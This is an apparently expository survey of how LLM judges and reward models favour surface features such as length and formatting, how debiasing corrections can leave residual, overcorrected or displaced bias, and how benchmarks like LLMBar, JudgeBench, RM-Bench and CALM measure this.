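# Measuring residual and displaced bias after debiasing LLM judges

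## What a judge's bias is, and what can happen to it after a correction

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers, usually ones written by other language models. It reads an instruction and one or more answers, then returns a score or picks the better of two. Developers started using LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics compare an answer with a reference text, which open-ended questions rarely have. Judges are now used to compare models on benchmarks, filter training data and provide a training signal for new models.

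Many LLM judges favour long answers, tidy formatting, citations or a confident tone, even when the content is wrong. These are surface features, which should not by themselves decide the verdict. Researchers have published many procedures meant to remove such preferences. It is hard to check whether these procedures work, because a preference can partly survive, reverse, or move to another feature that nobody measured.

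### Two kinds of judge, and how verdicts become training labels

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives its grading instructions as text and writes out a verdict, often after some reasoning. A reward model is a judge trained to output one number for an answer. This difference limits which biases each can have and which corrections can work on it. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of two answers cannot affect its scores, whereas a prompted judge that reads both may favour the first. A written warning about bias only makes sense for a judge that follows instructions, while a reward model's score can be corrected by subtraction because it is a number.

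Both kinds shape other models. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one example, from the training of the Japanese and English model LLM-jp-4. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt, and a judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. If the top score exceeded 6 and was at least 2 points above the bottom score, the top answer became the "chosen" one and the bottom answer the "rejected" one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs, then made the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The smaller version of LLM-jp-4 learned from 154,561 pairs, nearly all made this way (a small safety set had its own scale).

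If the judge in this recipe favors length, longer answers win more often and the labels carry an unintended preference for them. The LLM-jp team expected this and threw out every pair in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The filter limits the length gap within a pair but doesn't change the judge, so the longer answer can still win too often in the remaining pairs. The developers of a Cantonese model collected no human preference labels and relied on scores from Gemini 3.5 Flash. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that their rules required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, which built a length preference into the labels by design, regardless of any bias in the judge.

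The evidence suggests that some of a judge's bias reaches the trained model, but it does not isolate the judge's effect. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model whose training pairs were labelled by a rule of thumb (the bigger model's answer wins). The paper gives GPT-4o's preference for length as a likely explanation but does not test it separately. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports a length bias in the open model's preference pairs before filtering. At the 80th percentile, the two answers in a pair differed by 538 tokens where a GPT model had judged them, and by 564 tokens where a rule of thumb had supplied the label. Part of the length signal was presumably in the answers before any judge saw them, which is a reason for caution about blaming the judge.

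A judge's preferences may also spread to topics that the training pairs barely cover. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked models to recommend consumer brands. GPT-4o had rated all the preference pairs used to train one open model, Tulu 3, and those pairs contained almost no brand comparisons. In categories where GPT-4o's recommendation differed from the favourite of Tulu's base model, DPO moved Tulu's choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. Parikh queried a later release of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data, and he presents the judge as a possible cause, not a proven one. If the judge did cause the shift, a list of the features in the training pairs would not reveal everything that a judge passes on.

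### Bias and judgement error

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give a definition precise enough to test, as the basis for their benchmark JudgeBiasBench. Write Q for the quality of each answer as a response to the instruction, Z for its task-irrelevant attributes such as tone or formatting, and C for the context in which the judge meets the answers, for example their order or a remark that most people prefer the second one. An ideal judge computes its verdict from the Q of each answer alone. A real judge computes

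verdict = f(Q, Z, C).

The judge is biased when changing Z or C systematically changes the verdict while every Q stays the same. Judgement error is a different failure, in which the judge gets Q itself wrong because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see which answer is better.

Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. One correctly picks 0.9, and the other picks 0.11 and cites an invented reference book. If the judge chooses correctly when neither answer has a citation but switches when the citation is added, it has a bias towards authority. Now suppose the question is the square root of 36, and one answer gives 6 while the other gives 7 "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that prefers 7 has failed to check a multiplication. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks also counted this second kind of failure as bias.

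You can seldom tell from one wrong verdict which failure produced it. The judge that endorses the fake citation might be bad at decimals rather than swayed by the citation, and you can check by deleting the citation and asking again. Bias can also produce correct verdicts. A judge that always picks the longer answer is right whenever the longer answer is better, so it will score highly on a test set where that is common.

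A correction can make a judge more accurate without making it less biased. For example, a judge made to think for longer may catch more multiplication errors, which raises its accuracy on a set of tricky pairs. This looks like debiasing, but the judge may still respond to length or citations exactly as it did before.

Somebody also has to decide which features are irrelevant to the task. Length is irrelevant when the question is about decimals, but it is central when the request is for a two-line summary. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as spurious when it provides no further information about an answer's true quality, given the prompt and the other measured features. Many real features are neither clearly spurious nor clearly relevant. A longer proof may be padded, or it may contain the step that the shorter one skipped.

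### The families of correction

Some corrections leave the judge's parameters alone and change how it works through a case:

- A warning in the prompt tells the judge which bias to watch for before it compares the answers; Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this, along with a variant in which the judge criticises its own first verdict and then decides again.
- Order swapping puts the same two answers to the judge in both orders, and the evaluator averages the scores or accepts only a verdict that holds both times.
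- An external detector is a second model that reads the judge's verdict and, if it finds signs of bias, sends back an explanation for the judge to reconsider, as in the Reasoning-based Bias Detector of *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025).

Others change the judge or its scores:

- Retraining on counterexamples adds pairs in which the worse answer carries the attractive feature, and trains the judge to reject that answer.
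- Removal of directions looks inside the model for a direction in its activations that tracks a feature such as length, and cancels it; *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies this to reward models.
- Statistical adjustment estimates how much the score rises with a feature and subtracts that amount afterwards.

### What can happen to the bias

The target bias is the one a procedure is meant to remove, and every other bias is off-target. The good outcome is removal, in which the judge stops responding to the feature and otherwise grades as before.

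Residual bias is the part of the target bias that remains after a correction. After Zhou and colleagues retrained judges on counterexamples, adding a biasing feature still overturned 9 to 12 percent of the verdicts that were correct without it. A mathematical model in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows one way this can happen. The model concerns classifiers that rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but not elsewhere. An ordinary logistic classifier gives the shortcut zero weight if it trains only on examples with the shortcut scrambled, but if the training data also includes unscrambled examples, the weight shrinks without reaching zero. Alavi did not study judges, but a judge trained on a mix of ordinary pairs and counterexamples is in a similar position.

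Overcorrection means the judge now penalises the feature it used to favour, or useful information that comes with it. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes. The correction may be too large, in which case a smaller one fixes the problem. Or the preference being corrected may have been partly legitimate, as with the proof that needed its extra step. Changing the size of the correction then generally doesn't help, because every reduction in the bias also removes something the judge ought to count. A correction can also push in the wrong direction from the start. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares five prompted judges, three of which preferred longer answers, with values between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where positive numbers mean longer answers win. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards concise answers at −0.12. A length penalty that suits the first three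 would make Claude's existing bias worse.

Displaced bias is a preference for another surface feature that appears or grows because the target bias was corrected. Researchers encountered this problem in image and text classifiers before they studied it in judges. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of that earlier work, warns that a model which loses a known shortcut may start to exploit an unknown one, and that the standard evaluation only checks the known ones. In judges, it is easy to find corrections that worsen results on tests for other biases. When Yin and colleagues used the external detector with one judge, Gemma 4 26B A4B, its accuracy rose from 0.764 to 0.894 on pairs that test for a preference for verbose answers. On the test for position bias, however, the share of cases in which it gave the same verdict in both orders fell from 0.837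 to 0.604. This drop does not establish displacement, because the second round of judging may have made the verdicts less stable in general, without any preference moving from length to position.

The last outcome is loss of the ability to tell good answers from bad. A judge that chooses at random has no length bias, so a bias score alone would rank it above every useful judge. Corrections can accidentally weaken this ability. Usually, one language model creates a counterexample by editing an answer, and a second checks whether the substance is unchanged. Alavi worked out what happens in the linear model when the checker accepts an edit that changed the substance and the old label is kept. In simulations with otherwise noise-free data, one such mistake among 1,000 training points drove accuracy on the worst-affected group to zero after 873 training steps, when the classifier fitted the bad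 example. Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every example, restored some tolerance for mistakes. The case is extreme because the model's remaining shortcuts were perfectly reliable in training, as they rarely are in real data.

### A worked example

These outcomes are easy to confuse, even in a case simple enough to calculate by hand. Let a judge's score be

score = Q + 0.5L + 0.1F,

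where L is the length of an answer and F the amount of formatting. Both are standardised, so one unit is one standard deviation. They correlate at 0.6, since long answers tend to have more headings and bullet points. Quality Q is independent of both. The judge therefore has a strong length bias and a mild formatting bias.

There are two ways to measure each bias. The weight of a feature is how much one more unit of it adds to the score when quality and the other feature stay fixed. The raw slope is the slope of a line fitted to the score against that feature alone. For length, the raw slope is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56, because longer answers usually have more formatting, which also raises the score. For formatting, it is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, four times the true weight.

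| | Resulting score | Weight on length | Weight on formatting | Raw slope, length | Raw slope, formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | Q + 0.5L + 0.1F | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| (a) Retrain without length | Q + 0.4F | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| (b) Subtract 0.56L | Q − 0.06L + 0.1F | −0.06 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.064 |
| (c) Subtract 0.5L | Q + 0.1F | 0 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

In case (a), a team hides length from the judge and retrains it to reproduce the old scores, in which each unit of length added 0.5. Formatting is still visible to the judge, and each unit of it predicts 0.6 units of length. The best fit therefore gives formatting a weight of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The bias has moved to formatting, so between two answers of the same quality and length, each extra unit of formatting now adds 0.4 to the score, up from 0.1.

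Raw slopes are misleading here. The slope on formatting is 0.40 both before and after the correction, so comparing the two shows no change. The slope on length drops to 0.24, which looks like residual length bias, although the judge cannot see length. A team that treated the 0.24 as length bias and subtracted 0.24L from the score would bring the length slope to zero, but it would also give the judge a real penalty on length and leave the formatting weight at 0.4.

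Case (b) is the standard statistical adjustment, carried out with the wrong slope. The team fits a line of score against length, finds a slope of 0.56 and subtracts 0.56L, which makes the correlation between score and length exactly zero. But 0.06 of that slope came from formatting, so the correction removes more than length contributed. At equal quality and formatting, a longer answer now loses 0.06 per unit of length. The usual check can't detect this small overcorrection because it uses the same slope as the correction.

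Published results often take that form. *One Bias After Another* reports that, for one strongly length-biased reward model built on the older language model DeBERTa, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 after a length direction was removed. This is a large change in the right direction, but the correlation cannot show whether the model still slightly favors longer answers, now slightly penalizes them, or gives no weight to length but some credit for formatting.

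The 0.06 is small only because formatting has a small weight in this example. With a weight of 0.4, the same procedure would leave −0.24 on length. A correlation between quality and length also distorts the correction. If Q had a standard deviation of one and a correlation of 0.2 with length, as it might where thorough answers run longer, the raw slope would be 0.76. Subtracting it would leave a penalty of 0.26 on length, most of which would penalize thoroughness.

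Correction (b) is still better than (c) by one measure, the variance that surface features contribute to the scores. On this set of answers, that variance is 0.0064 under (b) and 0.01 under (c), because the slight length penalty under (b) cancels part of the formatting bonus. But this advantage depends on the correlation of 0.6 between length and formatting. If a model learned to write long answers with no formatting, and the correlation fell to zero, the variance would rise to 0.0136 under (b) and stay at 0.01 under (c).

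Case (c) subtracts exactly what length contributed. Lamparth and colleagues use this as their standard correction for a single feature. They estimate the weights of all the measured features together, then subtract the target feature's contribution. Length now has no weight, and formatting, which keeps its original weight of 0.1, is the judge's largest surface preference. The correction uncovered this bias but did not create it. A strict check on the raw length slope would still flag (c), because its slope is 0.06, while the slope in (b) is zero. The length weight of 0.5 is known in this example because it is in the formula. An analyst with real scores has to estimate it, and will get it wrong if formatting is missing from the regression or if quality is hard to measure.

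Even a clean removal like (c) can make particular verdicts worse. Suppose the better of two answers leads by 0.05 in quality, is one unit longer and has one unit less formatting. The original judge prefers it by 0.05 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.45. After (c), the margin is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, and the worse answer wins. This happens without any weight increasing, because the length bias had coincidentally outweighed the formatting bias in this pair.

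Alavi proves a general version of this for his classifiers. Removing a shortcut turns a group of cases from right to wrong exactly when that shortcut contributed at least as much as the group's remaining margin. Accuracy on the worst group never falls as more shortcuts are removed. In his simulations, the direction of the accuracy changes matched the theory in 99.4 percent of 19,200 combinations. Researchers on image classifiers call this pattern the Whac-a-Mole effect, and have described it as a model relying more on one shortcut after losing another. In Alavi's model, reliance on the remaining shortcuts does not increase. However, he assumes that the shortcuts are independent of each other once the label is fixed, which rules out case (a). When length and formatting are correlated at 0.6, either explanation could account for a drop in accuracy on heavily formatted pairs.

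A test has to separate the three cases because each calls for a different repair. In (a) the retraining caused the problem, so the team should redo it with examples in which length and formatting vary independently. In (b) the team needs a new estimate of the length weight that takes formatting into account. In (c) the length correction worked, so the team should keep it and decide whether a formatting weight of 0.1 is worth another round.

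An uncovered bias can still do harm once the judge is used to train another model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for every token, which left the reward model itself unchanged. Under the heaviest penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the trained model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

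## Test sets with attractive wrong answers: LLMBar and JudgeBench

No formula shows how much weight a real judge gives to length or formatting, so a test has to infer it from the judge's verdicts. An adversarial test set pairs answers so that the worse one looks better. A judge that still picks the better answer presumably did not rely on surface features. LLMBar, from 2023, is one such set, and researchers still use it to check new judging methods. JudgeBench, from 2024, also pairs right answers with wrong ones, but its wrong answers are no more polished than the right ones, and their mistakes are hard to find.

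### LLMBar

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar because many labels in earlier test sets were matters of taste. Human annotators had agreed on only 66 percent of pairs in AlpacaFarm and 63 percent in MT-Bench, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. One AlpacaFarm instruction asked for a yes-or-no question, and the two answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The first was labeled as preferable, though neither is objectively better. In LLMBar, one answer in each pair follows the instruction and the other does not.

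The set has 419 pairs. The 100 natural pairs come from existing preference datasets, and the team checked each one and rewrote it where necessary. The other 319 are adversarial and fall into four subsets, according to where the wrong answer comes from:

- **Neighbor (134 pairs).** A search finds an instruction that is close to the original but differs in meaning. A weak model, LLaMA-7B, usually answers the original, and the wrong answer is a stronger writer's reply to the neighbouring instruction. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The right answer is "96", while the wrong one explains the formula and never gives a number.
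- **GPTInst (92 pairs).** GPT-4 writes a similar instruction and ChatGPT answers that one. The original might ask what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong answer explains "bigger fish to fry".
- **GPTOut (47 pairs).** GPT-4 answers the original instruction, with orders to look correct while being unhelpful. One instruction asks for a sentence that reflects the order of the numbers 1 to 8. The wrong answer says that the numbers run from smallest to largest, without listing them.
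- **Manual (46 pairs).** The researchers wrote these themselves. To the question of what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017, the right answer is that there was an independence referendum. The wrong one is a paragraph about the region's culture, economy and politics that leaves out the vote.

Zeng and colleagues then filtered the candidates with four judges based on ChatGPT. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair, and the team dropped a pair if most of its verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. In the cube example, LLaMA-7B had answered 144, and they corrected the answer to 96.

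To measure human agreement, two members of the LLMBar team who had not worked on the labels judged each pair in a sample of 80. They agreed on 94 percent of the pairs (18 of 20 natural and 57 of 60 adversarial).

The judges of 2023 did much worse. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5 percent of the natural pairs but only 73.1 percent of the adversarial ones. The best prompt raised its adversarial score to 82.8 percent. ChatGPT scored 79.0 percent on the natural pairs and 32.0 percent on the adversarial ones, but its adversarial score is hard to interpret because the filter had kept the pairs that ChatGPT got wrong.

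A reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's human preferences is more informative because it wasn't used in the filter. It scored 38.0 percent on the adversarial pairs. A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50 percent, so the result suggests that the model favored the wrong answers for some reason. That reason could be a surface bias, but the filter could also have collected pairs that many models misunderstand in the same way.

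### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from difficult questions with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. For each of these, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, from college-level exam questions, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition mathematics and 42 on programming. The labels come from checks against known solutions, so they don't depend on human preference.

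Since the same model wrote both answers, they are similar in style. The right answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561. The team also removed answers whose only fault was formatting. On one anatomy question, GPT-4o found the correct option but typed "IIIIi" where the instructions required "IIIII". If that answer had been kept as a wrong answer, a judge could have rejected it for the typo without checking the anatomy.

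Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent with a plain prompt and 56.6 percent with a prompt that had it write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it replies, later reached 80.9 percent at its highest reasoning setting.

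Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's score of 50.9 percent as no better than random guessing, which is true if the guesser picks one answer at random and keeps it when the order changes. A judge that guesses again after the order changes gets both verdicts right on only 25 percent of pairs, so GPT-4o did poorly but better than that. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Mistral-7B came close to this, picking the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons and scoring 7.4 percent.

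LLMBar's scoring is more lenient because it averages accuracy over the two orders, so random guessing scores 50 percent. GPT-4 scored 64.2 percent on the Neighbor subset, and its verdict changed with the order on 10.4 percent of those pairs. Under JudgeBench's rule it would have scored 59.0 percent. Scores from the two sets are comparable only after this adjustment.

JudgeBench's rule also favours reward models, because the order of the answers doesn't affect them. The developer Skywork trained a reward model and a pairwise judge from the same small Llama model. The reward model scored 62.3 percent and the pairwise judge 53.4 percent, but the pairwise judge changed its verdict with the order on 18.9 percent of pairs. If each of those pairs counted as half right, as in LLMBar, the pairwise judge would score 62.9 percent and the gap would disappear.

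### Polish and hidden mistakes

LLMBar and JudgeBench measure different abilities. Most LLMBar pairs require little knowledge. For example, if the instruction asks for the surface area of a particular cube, anyone who reads it carefully can see that a formula doesn't answer it. A judge that picks the formula probably does so because that answer is fuller. JudgeBench mostly tests whether a judge can find a mistake in a long piece of reasoning, and a failure there is usually a judgement error.

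Tan and colleagues asked four models to solve the JudgeBench questions themselves. For three of them, the share solved was within about two percentage points of the share judged correctly. GPT-4o solved 54.6 percent and judged 56.6 percent correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6 percent and judged 64.3 percent correctly. It makes sense that a model that can't solve a problem will struggle to tell which of two solutions is right.

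The match is less close within subjects. Claude solved 88.1 percent of the programming questions but judged only 64.3 percent of the programming pairs correctly. Lack of programming skill can't explain the whole gap. Part of it could come from position bias, which the scoring rule penalizes, and part could be that reading someone else's code is harder than writing your own, but the score doesn't separate the two.

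A judge's score also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3 to 44.8, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6 to 53.9. Claude's pairs seem harder in general and especially hard for Claude, which may repeat its mistakes when it judges. LLMBar's GPTOut subset has the opposite problem. GPT-4 wrote its wrong answers, and Zeng and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage in recognising them.

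LLMBar isn't a pure test of bias either, because some of its wrong answers contain factual errors that a judge could miss even if the answers were plainly written. As with the invented citation, removing the polish and asking the judge again would show whether it was swayed by the polish or just missed the error, but neither benchmark includes versions without the polish.

### Current scores

GPT-4o's scores on JudgeBench are well out of date. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 judges on 154 JudgeBench pairs. Kimi-K3 was right on 93.5 percent, Qwen3.6-27B on 90.9 and Gemma 4 26B A4B on 89.6. Three other judges each scored 88.3.

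These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because Cao and colleagues drew their pairs from a pool of 617, larger than the original 350, and asked for each overall verdict with the answers in one order only. Still, the progress looks real. If Kimi-K3 did equally well in the other order, its score under the original rule would be above o3-mini's 80.9, at between 87.0 and 93.5 depending on how many of its mistakes were the same in both orders.

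JudgeBench still separates strong judges from weak ones, but I would not use it to rank the strongest.

The gap between 93.5 and 88.3 is eight pairs, and with 154 pairs each score has a margin of error of four or five points. Differences are large further down the ranking, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71.4, Llama 4 Scout 59.7 and Qwen3.5-0.8B 48.1. Size explains only part of this, since Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.2 with 4 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.7 trillion. The amount of reasoning may matter more. In Tan and colleagues' tests, o3-mini's score rose from 70.6 to 80.9 when its reasoning setting went from low to high. Some of the newer judges may also have been trained on the questions, since JudgeBench has been public since 2024.

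*VERA* (2026), which proposes a method for making judges more reliable, gives recent LLMBar results for small judges. Its method raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 59.6 to 65.0 percent for a judge with 8 billion parameters, and from 57.1 to 70.2 percent for one with 14 billion. Both improved scores are still below GPT-4's 2023 score with a plain prompt, so the set is far from solved for judges of this size. It is unclear whether the set can separate the strongest current judges, because the paper's comparison figures for larger judges are GPT-4's old scores. The filter selected pairs that fooled ChatGPT in 2023, so a newer judge with different weaknesses may be fooled by few of them.

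### Full marks for disliking polish

A one-sided adversarial set, in which the attractive answer is always wrong, has a more basic flaw. A judge can get every pair right by rejecting whichever answer looks better, without reading either. This is a serious problem when testing a correction, because one that overcorrects and biases the judge against attractive answers can still score well.

Suppose a judge can decide 60 of every 100 pairs on content. It is unsure about the other 40, and picks the more polished answer. The table shows how many pairs it gets right on 100 one-sided pairs and 100 mirrored pairs, before and after three possible corrections. In the mirrored set, the worse answer is more polished in 50 pairs and the better answer is more polished in the other 50.

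| Judge | One-sided pairs (of 100) | Mirrored, polish on worse answer (of 50) | Mirrored, polish on better answer (of 50) | Mirrored total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: picks polish when unsure | 60 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Bias removed: guesses when unsure | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Overcorrected: picks the plain answer when unsure | 100 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Ruined: always picks the plain answer | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

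On the one-sided pairs, the overcorrected judge scores higher than the judge with no remaining bias, and the ruined judge ties for the highest score. A team that used this set to tune the strength of its correction would keep increasing it.

The mirrored total identifies the ruined judge, but it is 80 for the other three. The original judge's extra errors when the polish is on the worse answer are offset by extra correct verdicts when it is on the better one. The total measures how well the judge can decide on content, and the bias shows only in the difference between the two halves. The original judge gets 20 more pairs right when the polish is on the better answer, the corrected judge does equally well on both halves, and the overcorrected judge gets 20 fewer right. A mirrored test should therefore always report the halves separately. It also needs more than 100 pairs in practice, because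 at 40 out of 50, each half has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which would hide a mild bias.

Cao and colleagues used pairs in which the right answer was plain and the wrong one was elaborate and formatted. The longer answer was right only 3.8 percent of the time. When they refitted the weights their judges gave to different qualities, average accuracy on such pairs rose from 65.1 to 94.4 percent. They suggest the style difference as a plausible reason.

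### Ways to balance a test set

LLMBar's natural subset can help detect overcorrection, because its wrong answers were not deliberately polished. In one pair, the instruction asks for an imaginative prediction of what happens when a chicken walks into a library, and the worse answer is dull and realistic. If a correction raises a judge's score on the adversarial subset but lowers it on the natural subset, it is reasonable to suspect overcorrection.

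However, the protection is weak. Nobody balanced the natural pairs so that the better answer is the more polished one half the time, and a judge that had started to penalize long answers would lose points only on pairs where the longer answer is better. There are also only 100 pairs, and GPT-4 already judged 93.5 percent of them correctly.

Two of the adversarial subsets, Neighbor and GPTInst, would be fairly easy to mirror. In both, the wrong answer is a reply to a different instruction, and usually a good one. If the judge is given the same two answers with that other instruction, the polished answer becomes the right one. For example, if the instruction is "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?", the formula is correct and "96" does not answer the question. Since the two texts stay the same, this balances every surface feature, including ones nobody has thought to measure. Someone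 would have to check each new label by hand, and many of the reversed pairs would be as easy as the cube example, so they might only expose a severe overcorrection.

*RM-Bench* (2024) balances style across right and wrong answers. Each prompt has three right answers and three wrong ones, written in the same three styles. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), these are concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. *RM-R1* (2025) reports 129 prompts on chat, 441 on safety, 529 on mathematics and 228 on code.

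The judge compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Hard accuracy is the share it gets right among the three comparisons where the right answer has the simpler style. Normal accuracy covers the three where the styles match, and easy accuracy covers the three where the right answer is more elaborate. Each style appears equally often on the right and wrong side, so a judge can't beat chance by choosing on style alone. A judge that always picks the more elaborate answer, and guesses when the styles match, gets 100 percent on easy, 50 on normal and 0 on hard. One that always picks the simpler answer gets the reverse, so both average 50 percent.

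In 2024, RM-Bench tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat random guessing when style favored the wrong answer. Style still causes problems for some recent judges. On Cao and colleagues' plain-against-formatted pairs, one of the hard comparisons, Kimi-K3 scored 83.6 percent before any adjustment, Gemma 3 27B scored 46.9 percent, and Mistral-Small-24B scored only 29.7 percent, despite scoring 61.7 percent on JudgeBench. A score that far below 50 percent is hard to explain by missing knowledge alone. It would still be better to have Mistral's accuracy on the same prompts with matching styles, a comparison that the full RM-Bench includes but a single pairing does not.

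### Reading a change by subset

The three RM-Bench accuracies can distinguish a judge that has lost a bias from one that has only become better at judging. The judge in the table above, for example, decides 60 percent of pairs on content and picks the polished answer when unsure.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Bias removed, same ability | 80 | 80 | 80 |
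| Settles 80 percent on content, same habit when unsure | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Overcorrected, same ability | 60 | 80 | 100 |

Hard accuracy rises from 60 to 80 in both the second and third rows, but only the second judge has lost its preference for polish. The third still has the preference, but has fewer doubtful cases where it can affect the verdict. Normal accuracy distinguishes the two judges, because it rises only when a judge gets better at assessing content. Easy accuracy should fall when a bias is removed, because the bias had led the judge to the right answer on some of those pairs. A team that rejects any correction that lowers accuracy on any set would therefore reject the second judge's, even though it removed the bias.

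LLMBar has no such grid, but its subsets are still worth examining separately. These are GPT-4's results with three of Zeng and colleagues' prompts. Under the rules, the judge must prioritize following the instruction and mark down answers that contain more or less than it requires. With the fullest prompt, the judge also writes its own criteria and reference answer.

| Subset | Pairs | Plain prompt | With rules | With rules, criteria and reference |
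|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Neighbor | 134 | 64.2 | 78.7 | 85.4 |
| GPTInst | 92 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| GPTOut | 47 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 72.3 |
| Manual | 46 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial average | 319 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |

The adversarial average rises by 9.7 points from the plain prompt to the fullest one. That average gives each subset equal weight, so a Manual pair counts almost three times as much as a Neighbor pair. If every pair counted equally, the gain would be 13.3 points, so papers that average differently could report quite different gains from the same verdicts.

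Most of the gain comes from Neighbor and GPTInst, where the wrong answer replies to a different instruction. A prompt that makes the judge check the instruction should help there, whether or not it reduces the judge's bias toward polished answers. On GPTOut, where the wrong answer addresses the instruction but is bad, the score fell from 76.6 to 72.3. That difference of four verdicts out of 94 is too small to show real harm, but there is no sign of the improvement seen elsewhere. If the prompt had reduced a general bias toward polish, GPTOut should have improved too, so better checking of the instruction fits the pattern more closely.

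The rule against extra content may also cause overcorrection. It helps on pairs where the wrong answer includes too much, which are common in LLMBar, but it could hurt where the extra content is useful. The small rise on the natural pairs is mildly reassuring, though only pairs with useful extra content could show whether the rule overcorrects.

JudgeBench can serve as a control alongside these sets. Its right and wrong answers have almost the same average length, so a correction that only removes a length bias should leave the score roughly unchanged. A clear fall would suggest that the judge has become worse at finding mistakes or less consistent when the order of the answers changes. If the score clearly rises, that would suggest better reasoning, which may also explain part of any gain on LLMBar.

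Even a balanced test set can hide displaced bias if the report gives only averages. In the earlier example of the team that retrained its judge without length, the weight on length fell from 0.5 to 0, and the weight on formatting rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose that on RM-Bench a detailed answer has one more unit of length than a concise one, markdown adds one unit of formatting, and the right answer's lead in quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The judge then gets a hard comparison right whenever that lead exceeds the wrong answer's style bonus.

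| Hard comparison (right answer against wrong answer) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concise against detailed plain text | 50 | 100 |
| Detailed plain text against detailed markdown | 90 | 60 |
| Concise against detailed markdown | 40 | 60 |
| Hard accuracy | 60 | 73 |

Hard accuracy rises by 13 points, and easy and normal accuracy stay at 100 percent. The new formatting bias shows only in the second row, where both answers are detailed and only the wrong one has markdown. The judge now fails on 40 percent of these pairs, up from 10 percent.

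## Experiments that add one surface feature at a time

An adversarial pair can show that a judge prefers a worse answer, but usually not why, because the two answers tend to differ in many ways. A perturbation test changes only one feature. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B. The experimenter adds an invented citation to B, checks that B's substance hasn't changed, and has the judge compare the two again. If the judge now prefers B, the citation is a likely cause. One changed verdict could be chance, so the experimenter repeats the test on several hundred pairs and counts how many verdicts change.

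The two main test batteries of this kind are CALM and JudgeBiasBench. They differ in which answer they edit and which changes they count, and this affects what their results mean.

### CALM

Ye, Wang and colleagues built CALM to measure 12 types of bias in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025). In four tests, GPT-4-Turbo rewrites an answer. It lengthens the worse answer (verbosity), gives an answer an emotional tone (sentiment), supports it with an invented book, quotation or web address (authority), or scrambles the reasoning of the better answer (fallacy oversight). Four other tests leave the answers unchanged and give the judge irrelevant information: which model wrote each answer, that most people prefer one of them, that one assistant loves pasta, or that an answer's author is, for example, a refugee. Another test swaps the order of the answers (position).

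The remaining three types work differently. One compares the judge's accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning, and another checks whether a judge scores a revised answer higher when it can see the revision history. For the third, self-preference, Ye and colleagues divide the score a judge gives its own answer by the score other judges give the same answer. This ratio can't separate self-preference from leniency, because a lenient judge gives all answers high scores.

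The nine perturbation tests use two measures. Let y be the judge's first verdict on a pair, ŷ its verdict after the edit, and y′ its verdict when it sees the unaltered pair a second time. Then

robustness rate = share of pairs with ŷ = y

consistency rate = share of pairs with y′ = y.

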